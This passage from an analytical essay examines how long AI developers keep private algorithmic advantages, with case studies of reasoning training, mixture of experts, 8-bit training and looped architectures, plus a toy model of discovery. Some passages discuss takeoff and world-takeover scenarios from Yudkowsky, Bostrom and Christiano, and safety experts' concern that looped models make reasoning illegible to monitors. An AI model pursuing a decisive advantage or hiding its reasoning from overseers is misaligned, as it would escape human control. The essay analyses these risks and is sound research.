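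The data and code are public, so anyone could rerun the regression with active parameters and lower estimates for the closed models. No published reply seems to have done so.

The researchers' broader conclusion, that no company or country is likely to dominate AI for long without superior access to compute, is reasonable for leads that last for years. Frontier compute grew by a factor of hundreds, even using the lower figure for GPT-4.5, and no frontier company's developer term comes close to that. A developer that stopped buying chips in 2023 could not have kept up through better methods alone.

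Between two rivals with equal compute, a secret 2x multiplier would add 0.24 to the log-odds of the developer that has it, raising a score of 80% to between 83% and 84%. That gain is small compared with the effect of two years of growth in compute, but the multiplier would halve the cost of a training run. On a test with a maximum score, such a lead also becomes harder to see as models improve, because the same 0.24 adds fewer percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues, some of them from the same MIT group, show that related measures without an upper limit, such as the number of nines in a model's reliability, can keep showing the difference.

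### Small models with large teachers

The highest factors in the study belong to companies that released many small models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether developers of larger models were less efficient and found a tendency in that direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. They suggested that the tendency might arise because companies can run more experiments at small scale.

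Uncounted teacher compute is at least as plausible an explanation for Nvidia. One of Nvidia's entries in the study is Minitron 4B (4.19 billion parameters). According to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Nvidia made it by cutting parts out of a model with 15.6 billion parameters (the teacher) and retraining what was left on the teacher's outputs. The study lists Minitron's training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP. This corresponds to about 100 billion training tokens, which covers the retraining but not the training of the teacher.

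If the parent had been trained on one trillion tokens, a conservative assumption, it would have needed 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 37 times as much as the study counts for Minitron. Including that compute would make Minitron look 38 times less efficient. If the same were true of all Nvidia's models, the company's factor would fall from 61x to about 1.6x. That is an extreme assumption, because Nvidia has other kinds of models, and it could spread the compute for one parent over several smaller ones. Even so, leaving out the parent could account for nearly all of the largest developer factor in the study.

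Minitron also matters to the study's claim about progress below the frontier. The researchers looked for the model with the least compute that scored at least 15%. They started with Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP, and ended with Minitron, a 50-fold saving that they attributed about equally to developer-specific methods and shared progress. With the hypothetical parent included, the saving is only about 1.3-fold. The 50-fold figure is still a fair measure of how cheap it became to produce a model at that level for someone who already had a bigger one. (With small developers included, the researchers found an 8,000-fold saving.)

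Microsoft's 60x advantage is harder to separate into its causes. Its Phi models are small too, and Microsoft trained them partly on synthetic text written by larger models. The study doesn't count the compute used to train those larger models, but there's no obvious way to decide how much of it to assign to Phi. Carefully chosen synthetic text may also help more on a test of academic questions like MMLU-Pro than in general use. Microsoft and Nvidia both described their approaches publicly, so whatever advantage remains after these corrections comes at least partly from methods that outsiders could read about.

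### Leads that come and go

The regression uses a single term for each developer over the whole two and a half years, so it can only detect a lasting advantage. Suppose a company is four times as efficient as its rivals for six months, level with them for the other twenty-four, and releases models at a steady rate. Its average advantage is 4^(6/30), or about 1.3x. The rest of its lead goes into the residuals of the few models it trained while it was ahead. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say they had too few models to let the developer terms change over time.

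After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile among the ten major developers is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the gap is 186 times. The researchers suggest that experimentation, specialisation, differences in fine-tuning and innovations that arrive partway through the period may contribute to these gaps. Errors in the compute figures must also contribute.

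A temporary lead is hard to detect in so much noise. If the residuals follow a bell curve, a 41x gap between those percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log-odds, or roughly 4x in compute. A 2x lead is less than half a standard deviation. The company would have to train about seventeen independent models during the lead for their average to be two standard errors above its usual level. No frontier developer releases that many separately trained models in half a year.

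The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute they use while answering would distort the comparison. With them included, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier, but its share was smaller. The roughly tenfold compute saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds, more than the shared progress the regression found over the whole period. OpenAI had this method before its rivals released anything comparable, so the main regression omits one of the clearest cases of a private advance in the years it covers.

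## Methods that were private and later became known

To measure how long a method stayed private, outsiders need to know when it first worked inside the company. Companies rarely disclose that date, but OpenAI has done so for reasoning training, the advance that Mertens and colleagues had to leave out of their main regression.

### From RLSlow to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results to convince him OpenAI could scale up reasoning training came in mid-2023, from a research project called RLSlow.

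The method uses questions whose answers a computer can check. A developer gives a pretrained model a mathematics problem with a known answer and has it make several attempts, each a long chain of thought followed by an answer. A program compares the answers with the correct one, and the optimiser then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against tests. Nobody has to write worked solutions or mark each step.

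DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i (1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), and A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

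The first public sign of the method behind OpenAI's o1 came in November 2023, when the company's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman and news leaked of an internal project called Q*. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* quotes the leaked claim that the new model could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. Outsiders heard almost nothing more about the method for ten months, apart from a new code name, Strawberry.

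On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and published results for a stronger version, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 papers of AIME, a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think. It published a few complete chains of thought but showed users only summaries. Pachocki says the main reason for withholding the full chains was to avoid any pressure to tidy up the model's reasoning, which OpenAI wanted to monitor, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

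DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME papers but did somewhat worse than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The lag from RLSlow to R1 was about nineteen months. OpenAI stayed silent for roughly the first fourteen, and imitation took only the last four or so. If OpenAI had used its reasoning models internally and released nothing, that imitation would not have begun.

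R1 matched the results that OpenAI had shown in September, but by then OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, which scored 96.7% on the same AIME papers in December 2024. In mid-2023, OpenAI had only early results, and it took more than a year to turn them into o1. The roughly tenfold compute saving on some science and mathematics tests, mentioned earlier, applies to the finished models, so the advantage was probably much smaller for a good part of those fourteen months.

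### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek told outsiders far more in its R1 paper than OpenAI had. The paper describes an experiment, R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, V3, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward had only two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so.

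R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added training stages for R1. DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable chains of thought and then ran the reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 good reasoning samples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, and retrained V3 on all of them. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning.

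The paper also reports that DeepSeek tried tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps, and models trained to grade each step, but could not get either to work well at scale. Interconnects had guessed that Q* used some sort of tree search, and several groups that tried to reproduce o1 took that approach. A rival that knew which approach to skip could save months. DeepSeek did not publish its training questions or training code.

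Days later, researchers at Berkeley replicated the result at small scale. They applied the same kind of training to a model with 3 billion parameters, using a number puzzle, and reported that it learned to search for answers and check them for less than $30 of computing time. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did not learn to do this.

### How much it helped to know that the method worked

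The fact that something is possible can be a large part of a secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that several people broke soon after the first person did. Its examples include reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite having little public information.

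Learning that a rival has succeeded can make a test worth funding. Suppose a full-scale test of an idea costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A company that gives the idea a 10% chance has an expected return of $5 million, less than the cost of the test, so it won't run it. After a rival has succeeded, the company might put the chance at 80%, which raises the expected return to $40 million.

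RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that researchers had explored the key ideas behind this kind of training before o1 and R1 made them mainstream. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on a small mathematics model. The gains were modest, with accuracy on one standard mathematics test rising from 46.8% to 51.7%. A month later, a team led by Havrilla (2024) found that reinforcement learning did not lead models to explore much beyond the solutions they could already produce after ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who read these papers in the spring of 2024 would have had good reason to spend their money on something else.

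Part of the explanation may be that the pretrained models were too weak. According to *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), abilities such as error correction are present in pretrained models, but drawing them out for complex tasks takes a lot of reinforcement-learning compute. If a model rarely solves a hard problem, reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reward. DeepSeek's pretrained models improved a great deal in 2024, so the company might have tried again with better results even if OpenAI had published nothing.

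DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, only 69 days after o1-preview. That is very little time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably already built much of what it needed. Google released a reasoning model in December. When R1 came out, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but o1's full chains of thought were hidden from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them.

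Still, no company released a comparable model before o1, and several did within months of it, which is probably not a coincidence. Rivals learned from the Q* leak that something at OpenAI could do mathematics, but not how well or at what cost, and ten months of rumour led to no known imitation. A convincing demonstration mattered more than the rumour. The four months are best read as the time a well-prepared rival needs after such a demonstration. Without one, a rival would have taken longer, though the prior work makes a delay of many years unlikely.

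DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1 despite having less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Most of that difference would come from pretraining, so it is weak evidence of how efficient either company's reasoning training was.

### Mixture of experts in GPT-4

OpenAI may have used a published method, mixture of experts, in GPT-4 without disclosing it. The difficult part of this method is the router, a small network inside a layer that selects which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. If it keeps selecting the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts layer for language models in 2017. In 2021 Google reported that it had trained GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model,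 with about a third of the energy used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz claimed on a podcast that it consisted of eight experts, and in July the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a detailed description of a model with sixteen experts, two of which process each token. SemiAnalysis gave about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 280 billion used per token, and 13 trillion training tokens. The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens, gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the training compute SemiAnalysis reported. The figures are consistent with each other, as those from a real training run would be, but someone could also have derived them from a good guess. OpenAI has never confirmed them.

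If the leak is right, published methods alone could have produced GPT-4's basic design, so the design created no private-public gap in the strict sense. OpenAI's advantage was knowing that the design worked in a leading commercial model and knowing how to train it. xAI finished pretraining Grok-1, a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters, in October 2023, four months after the first leak. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, a much smaller mixture of experts, two months later. Both companies could have got the idea from the leak or from Google's papers.

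In July 2024, a year after the leak, Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and no mixture of experts, explaining that it had chosen the ordinary design to keep training stable. It switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, almost two years after the leak, even though it had the papers, the compute and the rumour. A secret of this kind can therefore keep some value after a rival hears of it, at least if the rival doubts the rumour or lacks the engineering to act on it.

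### DeepSeek's methods as a test

DeepSeek's publications offer a rough test of whether outsiders find methods that the frontier developers lack. DeepSeek's best-known contribution is multi-head latent attention, which it published in May 2024 with its V2 model. This method shrinks the key-value cache, which normally holds a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer and attention head. It instead stores one short list of numbers per token and layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. In V2 the list has 576 numbers, while ordinary attention with the same heads would store 32,768, or 57 times as many.

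DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93.3% less memory for its key-value cache than the company's previous model and cost 42.5% less to train. Some of the memory saving came from using fewer layers and storing numbers at lower precision, and most of the training saving came from mixture of experts. V2's attention method mainly makes the model cheaper to run and barely changes the FLOP needed for pretraining. It may matter more for reasoning training, in which the model generates very large amounts of text.

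Other open developers did adopt the method. The Chinese company Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, fourteen months after DeepSeek's paper. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. They may have adopted it, already had something better, or decided that it wasn't worth the trouble, and none of this would have appeared in a public document. Amodei, in the praise quoted earlier, did not say whether American companies had found the same things first.

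At least one closed company trained a large model in 8-bit arithmetic before DeepSeek published a method for doing so. In November 2023, the American startup Inflection AI mentioned that it had trained its Inflection-2 model this way with about 10²⁵ FLOP, but it didn't publish its method. Such arithmetic can run twice as fast as 16-bit on the same chips but tends to lose accuracy. DeepSeek used it for much of the training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The company explained in detail how it had controlled the errors, and described its work as the first proof that this was feasible at very large scale. The gain is in chip speed, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress by the definition used here, but the case shows that a method can look new to the public a year after a company has used it.

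Epoch AI admires DeepSeek's attention method and GRPO, but argues that the most notable innovations, such as modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute. Pachocki similarly writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. This seems right for discoveries that need large experiments. DeepSeek's attention method probably didn't need them, since anyone short of memory had a reason to look for it.

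### The architecture of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models whose design outsiders can inspect, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both use mixture of experts. In each of its 36 layers, the larger model sends every token to four of 128 experts, so it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. The release proves that OpenAI was using mixture of experts by 2025, but not that GPT-4 had used it three years earlier.

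Nearly everything else in the architecture was familiar too. The layers alternate between attention over the whole text and attention over only the last 128 tokens, much like a pattern OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Groups of attention heads share their keys and values, as in many open models since 2023. A learned number lets a head attend to none of the text, which OpenAI's model card likens to two ideas that outsiders had published in 2023. The model does not use DeepSeek's attention method. A competent engineer could have assembled almost the whole design from public papers.

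OpenAI may have had no major architectural secrets by then, with its advantage coming from data and training. It was vague about both in the model card, where it wrote that the reasoning training resembled that of o3 but gave no recipe that others could follow. Alternatively, as noted earlier, OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of gpt-oss. It released GPT-5 two days later and disclosed nothing about its architecture. The first explanation fits the evidence that data has mattered more than architecture in public progress, but gpt-oss can't settle the question because OpenAI chose what went into it.

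### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

The technology publication The Information reported on the night of 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, as Reece (2026) noted in *Astra* the next day. OpenAI began to roll out the model on 3 September.

An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, uses some layers more than once before it produces a token. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, which runs through its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much arithmetic and key-value memory as a model with 44 separate layers, but the model needs to store only half as many layer parameters.

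The idea of looping a model's layers goes back at least to *Universal Transformers* (2018), in which a model applies one layer repeatedly and can stop sooner for easy tokens. In 2025 Google researchers found that a model with k layers looped L times could nearly match one with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). Another 2025 paper describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with a varying number of loops. Raschka reports that its score on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming results kept improving.

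The best public measure of the saving comes from *SMELT*, a paper that appeared the same month as Astra and that Raschka summarises. It compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same compute per token, total parameters and key-value memory. It estimated that looping cut the training compute needed for a given loss by 6.8 to 18%, a compute multiplier of 1.07x to 1.22x. Amodei would class that as a small gain. Results also depend on scale. In an earlier study, *Mixture-of-Recursions*, the ordinary Transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped models matched or beat it as size increased.

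OpenAI has confirmed less than the headlines implied. After the report, Pachocki wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of steps between reading one token and producing the next. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as SemiAnalysis reported, a token in Astra would pass through at most about 240. Raschka points out that Astra could reach that depth with ordinary layers, so the statement doesn't confirm looping, though he thinks looping is very likely. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to admitting that the model is looped. Pachocki also promised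 to share more about the architecture later.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, written some weeks later, treats the loops as established. It cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 30% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 79%. Loops save perhaps a fifth of training compute in public experiments, so either OpenAI's version is much better than the public ones or, as seems more likely, most of the difference between the models has another cause. Pachocki says better pretraining has made models much smarter even without written reasoning, and Raschka attributes Astra's performance mainly to data and training recipes.

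Nobody outside OpenAI knows when looping first worked there. The gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, don't use it, so OpenAI had either not adopted it by then or was keeping it back. Small open models with loops were already available when the report came out, so outsiders had the method before they knew OpenAI was using it. The report gave them a reason to try it at full scale. Several safety experts told Kahn that this worried them most, because they expected other companies to follow OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning.

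### The secrets that are missing

Someone eventually disclosed each of these methods. The sample excludes methods that are still secret, some of which may have been secret for longer than any method in it. Suppose a company has ten secrets, five of which come out after one year and five after five years. Someone who checks at the two-year mark will find only the first five, with an average lag of one year, although the average for all ten is three.

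The sample also favours methods that users can notice. A reasoning model takes longer to answer and writes thousands of extra tokens, so rivals could tell from its release what to look for. Customers would see no change from a better way of filtering text, or from most of the hundreds of small improvements that Altman described. Such methods may stay private until an employee takes them elsewhere or they become obsolete.

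Public dates can instead overstate the lags between frontier developers. Google or Anthropic may have had reasoning training working before September 2024 without mentioning it, in which case OpenAI's lead over them was shorter than it appears. The starting dates are also uncertain. Pachocki chose which early result to count as the first, and for the other methods the only available date is one by which a company had already finished a model.

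With those reservations, these are the lags for which there are dates:

| Method | Earliest known private use | First public sign | First documented outside use | Lag | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Mid-2023, OpenAI | November 2023 | November 2024, DeepSeek's preview; January 2025, R1 | About 17 months to the preview, 19 to R1 | Roughly 10x on some tests |
| Mixture of experts in a leading commercial model | By August 2022, OpenAI (unconfirmed) | June 2023 | October 2023, xAI's Grok-1 | At least 14 months | Disputed, perhaps 2x or more |
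| 8-bit training at large scale | By November 2023, Inflection AI | November 2023 | December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 | At least 13 months | Up to 2x in chip speed |
| Recurrent depth | Unknown, OpenAI (reported) | September 2026 | Small open models, before the report | Unknown | 1.07x–1.22x in public experiments |

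## Why one developer's progress can be more uneven than the average

A company that keeps a good method to itself for a year or more may pull ahead of rivals with the same chips. Before any of today's frontier developers existed, people were arguing about whether a single project could do this.

### The dispute over private insight

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had the best-known exchange in 2008, on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected an AI able to rewrite its own program to improve so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, wanted to judge such predictions by what economists had learned about innovation and growth. He later decided that their "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether improvements stay with the project that makes them.

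Yudkowsky thought advances would stay with the project that made them because AI systems were so different from each other. If two systems with different designs see the same apple, each forms its own internal concept of it, and neither can use the other's. He expected the same problem with improvements to a system's code, since it is much easier to change your own program than to sell the change to someone whose program works differently. He accepted that AIs sophisticated enough to understand the theory of AI could trade major insights, but he thought rapid growth would probably have started before there were many such AIs.

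Hanson replied that such incompatibility is typical of young technologies. Most begin in many styles and then converge on one, as cars did after some early makers had tried steam. Companies then compete on small variations, and those with odd standards fall behind. He found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead if developers shared an architecture and AI improved mainly by accumulating what he called content, the many small and separable parts of a system. Leaks would narrow the differences further.

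Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰). He thought this was still nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needed either more insights or much larger ones, but Hanson saw mostly variations on a few old ideas in AI research.

Hanson was largely right about standards. Nearly every frontier developer now uses some form of the Transformer, so a better optimiser can move easily between companies, and distillation lets a model learn from another model with a different design. But he also expected commercial developers to share more than academics did, and the largest ones now share less. Improvements can therefore stay local because companies with compatible designs refuse to publish, a reason that neither man emphasised.

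Hanson and Yudkowsky briefly discussed secrecy. Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed it after one, they would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". OpenAI said almost nothing about reasoning training for about fourteen months, despite a leak.

According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Bostrom thought a lead of months could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. He expected growth to accelerate once an AI system was responsible for most of its own improvement, which would make such an advantage possible even without a very fast takeoff. A six-month lead puts the front project 2x ahead when both projects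 grow 4x a year, but would put it 10x ahead if both grew 100x a year.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a leading project might gain this kind of advantage even if AI improved without sudden jumps. Kokotajlo later wrote that the argument "made a big mistake", so it adds little support to Bostrom's.

In 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. They discussed Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Christiano considered a project that could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that merely transformed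 the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He also thought that AI applications had historically depended relatively little on key insights.

Yudkowsky objected that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. By his account, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contained little innovation, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. His example closest to a trade secret was AlphaFold 2. He said its pieces had probably all appeared somewhere in the field before, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

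Christiano doubted that the AlphaGo jump was so large. In another conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the quality of chess engines over time. Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same area, as he and Christiano discussed that November. But EfficientZero came from university researchers who published their method, so even if it was a leap, it gave nobody a lasting private lead.

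AlphaFold 2 partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. DeepMind's private skill produced a jump that surprised specialists, as Yudkowsky said. But the academic team mentioned earlier nearly reproduced it within seven months, which is close to what Christiano would expect. A project can evidently pull ahead through private insight, so it is more useful to ask how large such insights are and how soon others have them.

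### A toy model of discovery

Suppose that each developer discovers improvements independently and at random, and that nobody copies anyone else. The sizes in this table are Amodei's, and the rates are assumptions that together give growth close to his 4x a year.

| Size of find | Finds per year | ln(size) | Contribution to mean log growth | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 4 | 0.182 | 0.729 | 0.133 |
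| 2x | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| 10x | 1/8 | 2.303 | 0.288 | 0.663 |
| Total | | | 1.364 | 1.036 |

Gains from separate discoveries multiply, so their logarithms add. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), those of a given size add their yearly rate times ln(size) to the mean of the year's total log gain, and their yearly rate times ln(size)² to its variance. The mean is 1.364, which corresponds to growth of e^1.364, or about 3.9x a year.

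The standard deviation is √1.036, or 1.018, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.018 ≈ 2.8. One standard deviation either side of the mean therefore runs from 1.4x to 11x a year for a single developer. For the average of five independent developers, the standard deviation is 1.018/√5 = 0.455, a factor of about 1.6, and the range is only 2.5x to 6.2x. (The average here is the geometric mean, which is the natural one for quantities that multiply.)

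The 10x finds account for 64% of the variance between developers (0.663 of 1.036) but only 21% of mean growth, most of which comes from smaller finds. A developer makes no 10x find in about 88% of years, and its growth in those years averages 2.9x. In a year with one 10x find, the average is 29x. Someone who watched a single developer for three or four years could easily see no 10x find and conclude that its progress was steady.

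Dividing the natural log of a find's size by 1.364 converts it into years of average progress. A 10x find equals about 1.7 years, a 2x find about six months, and a 1.2x find about seven weeks.

Hanson's question about the power of individual insights concerns the sizes in the table's first column. If every find were 1.2x, a developer would need about 7.5 of them a year to keep growing 3.9x. One standard deviation in its yearly growth would be a factor of 1.6, and the typical gap after a year between two developers that started level (one standard deviation of the difference between them) would be 2x. If every find were 10x, one every twenty months would give the same average growth, but the typical gap would be 12x. With the mixture in the table, it is 4.2x. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual mixture, and the assumed rate of one 10x find every eight years is probably the weakest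 part of the model.

Even with 10x discoveries, a developer averaging 3.9x a year would take about ten years to reach Hanson's factor of a million. Its rivals would be improving at the same average rate, so it would need extraordinary luck to get that far ahead of them.

### What copying does

Copying affects developers' growth rates as well as the gaps between them. If five developers kept the assumed rates and immediately copied every find, each would benefit from all five companies' discoveries and grow about 3.9⁵, or roughly 900x, a year. That is far above both the central outside estimates and Amodei's figure. So if each company finds gains of these sizes at roughly these rates, many of the finds must be duplicates, overlap with each other, or stay private.

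For a fair comparison, growth is 3.9x a year whether or not developers copy each other. When they do, each of the five therefore makes only a fifth as many discoveries itself as it would without copying, and takes the rest from the other four.

| When rivals copy a find | Typical gap between two developers after one year | After four years | Spread of the five-developer average over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
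| At once | None | None | 2.8x |
| After four months | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.6x |
| Never | 4.2x | 18x | 1.6x |

The four-month delay is roughly how long DeepSeek took to match o1 after OpenAI showed it. With that delay, a developer's lead is only what it has found in the past four months minus what its rival has found in the same period. The variance of the gap is 2 × (1/3) × (1.036/5) = 0.138, whose square root, 0.372, corresponds to 1.45x. The gap doesn't keep growing, because developers copy each other's old discoveries as fast as they make new ones. Without copying, the variance grows by 2 × 1.036 each year, so the gap keeps widening.

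The gap between developers can occasionally be large even if it is typically 1.5x. One of the developers makes a 10x discovery every eight years on average, and the others take four months to copy it, so about 4% of the time one developer has a 10x advantage that the others lack. If the lag were nineteen months, the full lag for reasoning training, this would rise to about 18% of the time, and the typical gap would settle at about 2.2x.

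The last column shows that copying makes the field average less smooth, which may be surprising. When all five developers copy a 10x find, the average jumps 10x. When nobody copies it, only the developer that found it jumps, and the geometric average of the five rises by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6x. Secrecy therefore widens the gaps between developers while smoothing the field's average progress.

### Unequal compute and overlapping finds

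Private discoveries can make up for having less compute, but a developer can't count on making them. Suppose one developer has a third of its rival's compute, the two start with equally good methods, and neither copies the other. After a year, the smaller developer has about a one in six chance of being ahead in effective compute. More than half of that chance comes from cases where it makes more 10x finds than its rival.

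More compute may also lead to more discoveries, because it allows more experiments. If the developer with more compute finds improvements of every size 50% more often, its efficiency grows 7.7x a year while its rival's grows 3.9x, so its advantage roughly doubles every year and luck matters less and less. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated algorithms relative to resources. That criticism seems fair for the years since 2008, although the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate if more compute leads to better algorithms.

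Discoveries are probably also correlated across developers, because companies read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run into the same problems at about the same scale. If half of the discoveries of each size reached all five developers at the same moment, the typical gap between two developers after a year would fall from 4.2x to 2.8x, while the spread of the field average would rise from 1.6x to 2.2x. Correlated discovery therefore has much the same effect as copying, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart, as with DeepSeek's R1.

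Gains may also fail to combine fully. In Gundlach's experiments, using four old components together hurt a model much less than their separate results implied. Suppose a 10x find is worth only 3.2x, half as much on a logarithmic scale, to a developer that already has other good methods. Mean growth would drop from 3.9x to 3.4x a year, but the spread for a single developer would drop more, from 2.8x to 2.1x, and the large finds would account for 31% of the variance instead of 64%. The original figures hold only if the sizes Amodei gives describe gains in finished models.

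Overlap can help the company that made the discovery, though. If a rival's methods already remove part of the same waste, a discovery that gives the first company a 10x gain might give the rival only 5x, leaving the first company 2x ahead even after the rival copies it. This is a weaker version of Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs, and it is plausible even when everyone uses Transformers.

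The toy model also holds the rates of discovery constant, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom both worried about rising rates. If a 10x discovery also helped its owner discover everything else 25% faster, a rival that never copied it would be about 14x behind after a year and 20x behind after two. At constant rates, the rival would stay 10x behind on average. Whether better AI systems speed up research this much is an empirical question that can't be settled with the toy model.

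### How long a lead lasts

A rival reaches the leader's present level either by copying the find or through its own ordinary progress, whichever comes first. If rivals copy after four months, the time they need to match a 10x find drops from about twenty months to four, and for a 2x find it drops from six months to four. A 1.2x find still takes them seven weeks to match, because ordinary progress gets them there before they copy it. Ordinary progress over four months comes to about 1.6x, so by this measure a 10x find that rivals copy after four months gives a lead no longer than a 1.6x find that nobody ever copies.

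The 10x lead is much larger while it lasts. But to use it, the developer has to start a training run, which can take months. If it then releases the model, it gives rivals the kind of demonstration that o1 gave DeepSeek.

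## How large observed leads are, and how fast they close

No released model has stayed at the top of the rankings for years. If private methods regularly put one developer far ahead for that long, its models should have stayed at the top too. Epoch AI identified the model with the highest ECI score on each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

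### Companies lead for longer than models

A company that replaces its own model at the top has not lost its lead. Epoch AI also lists the developer of each leading model, and in eight of the 17 changes OpenAI overtook itself. Only nine changes moved the lead from one company to another:

| Leading developer | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
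| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
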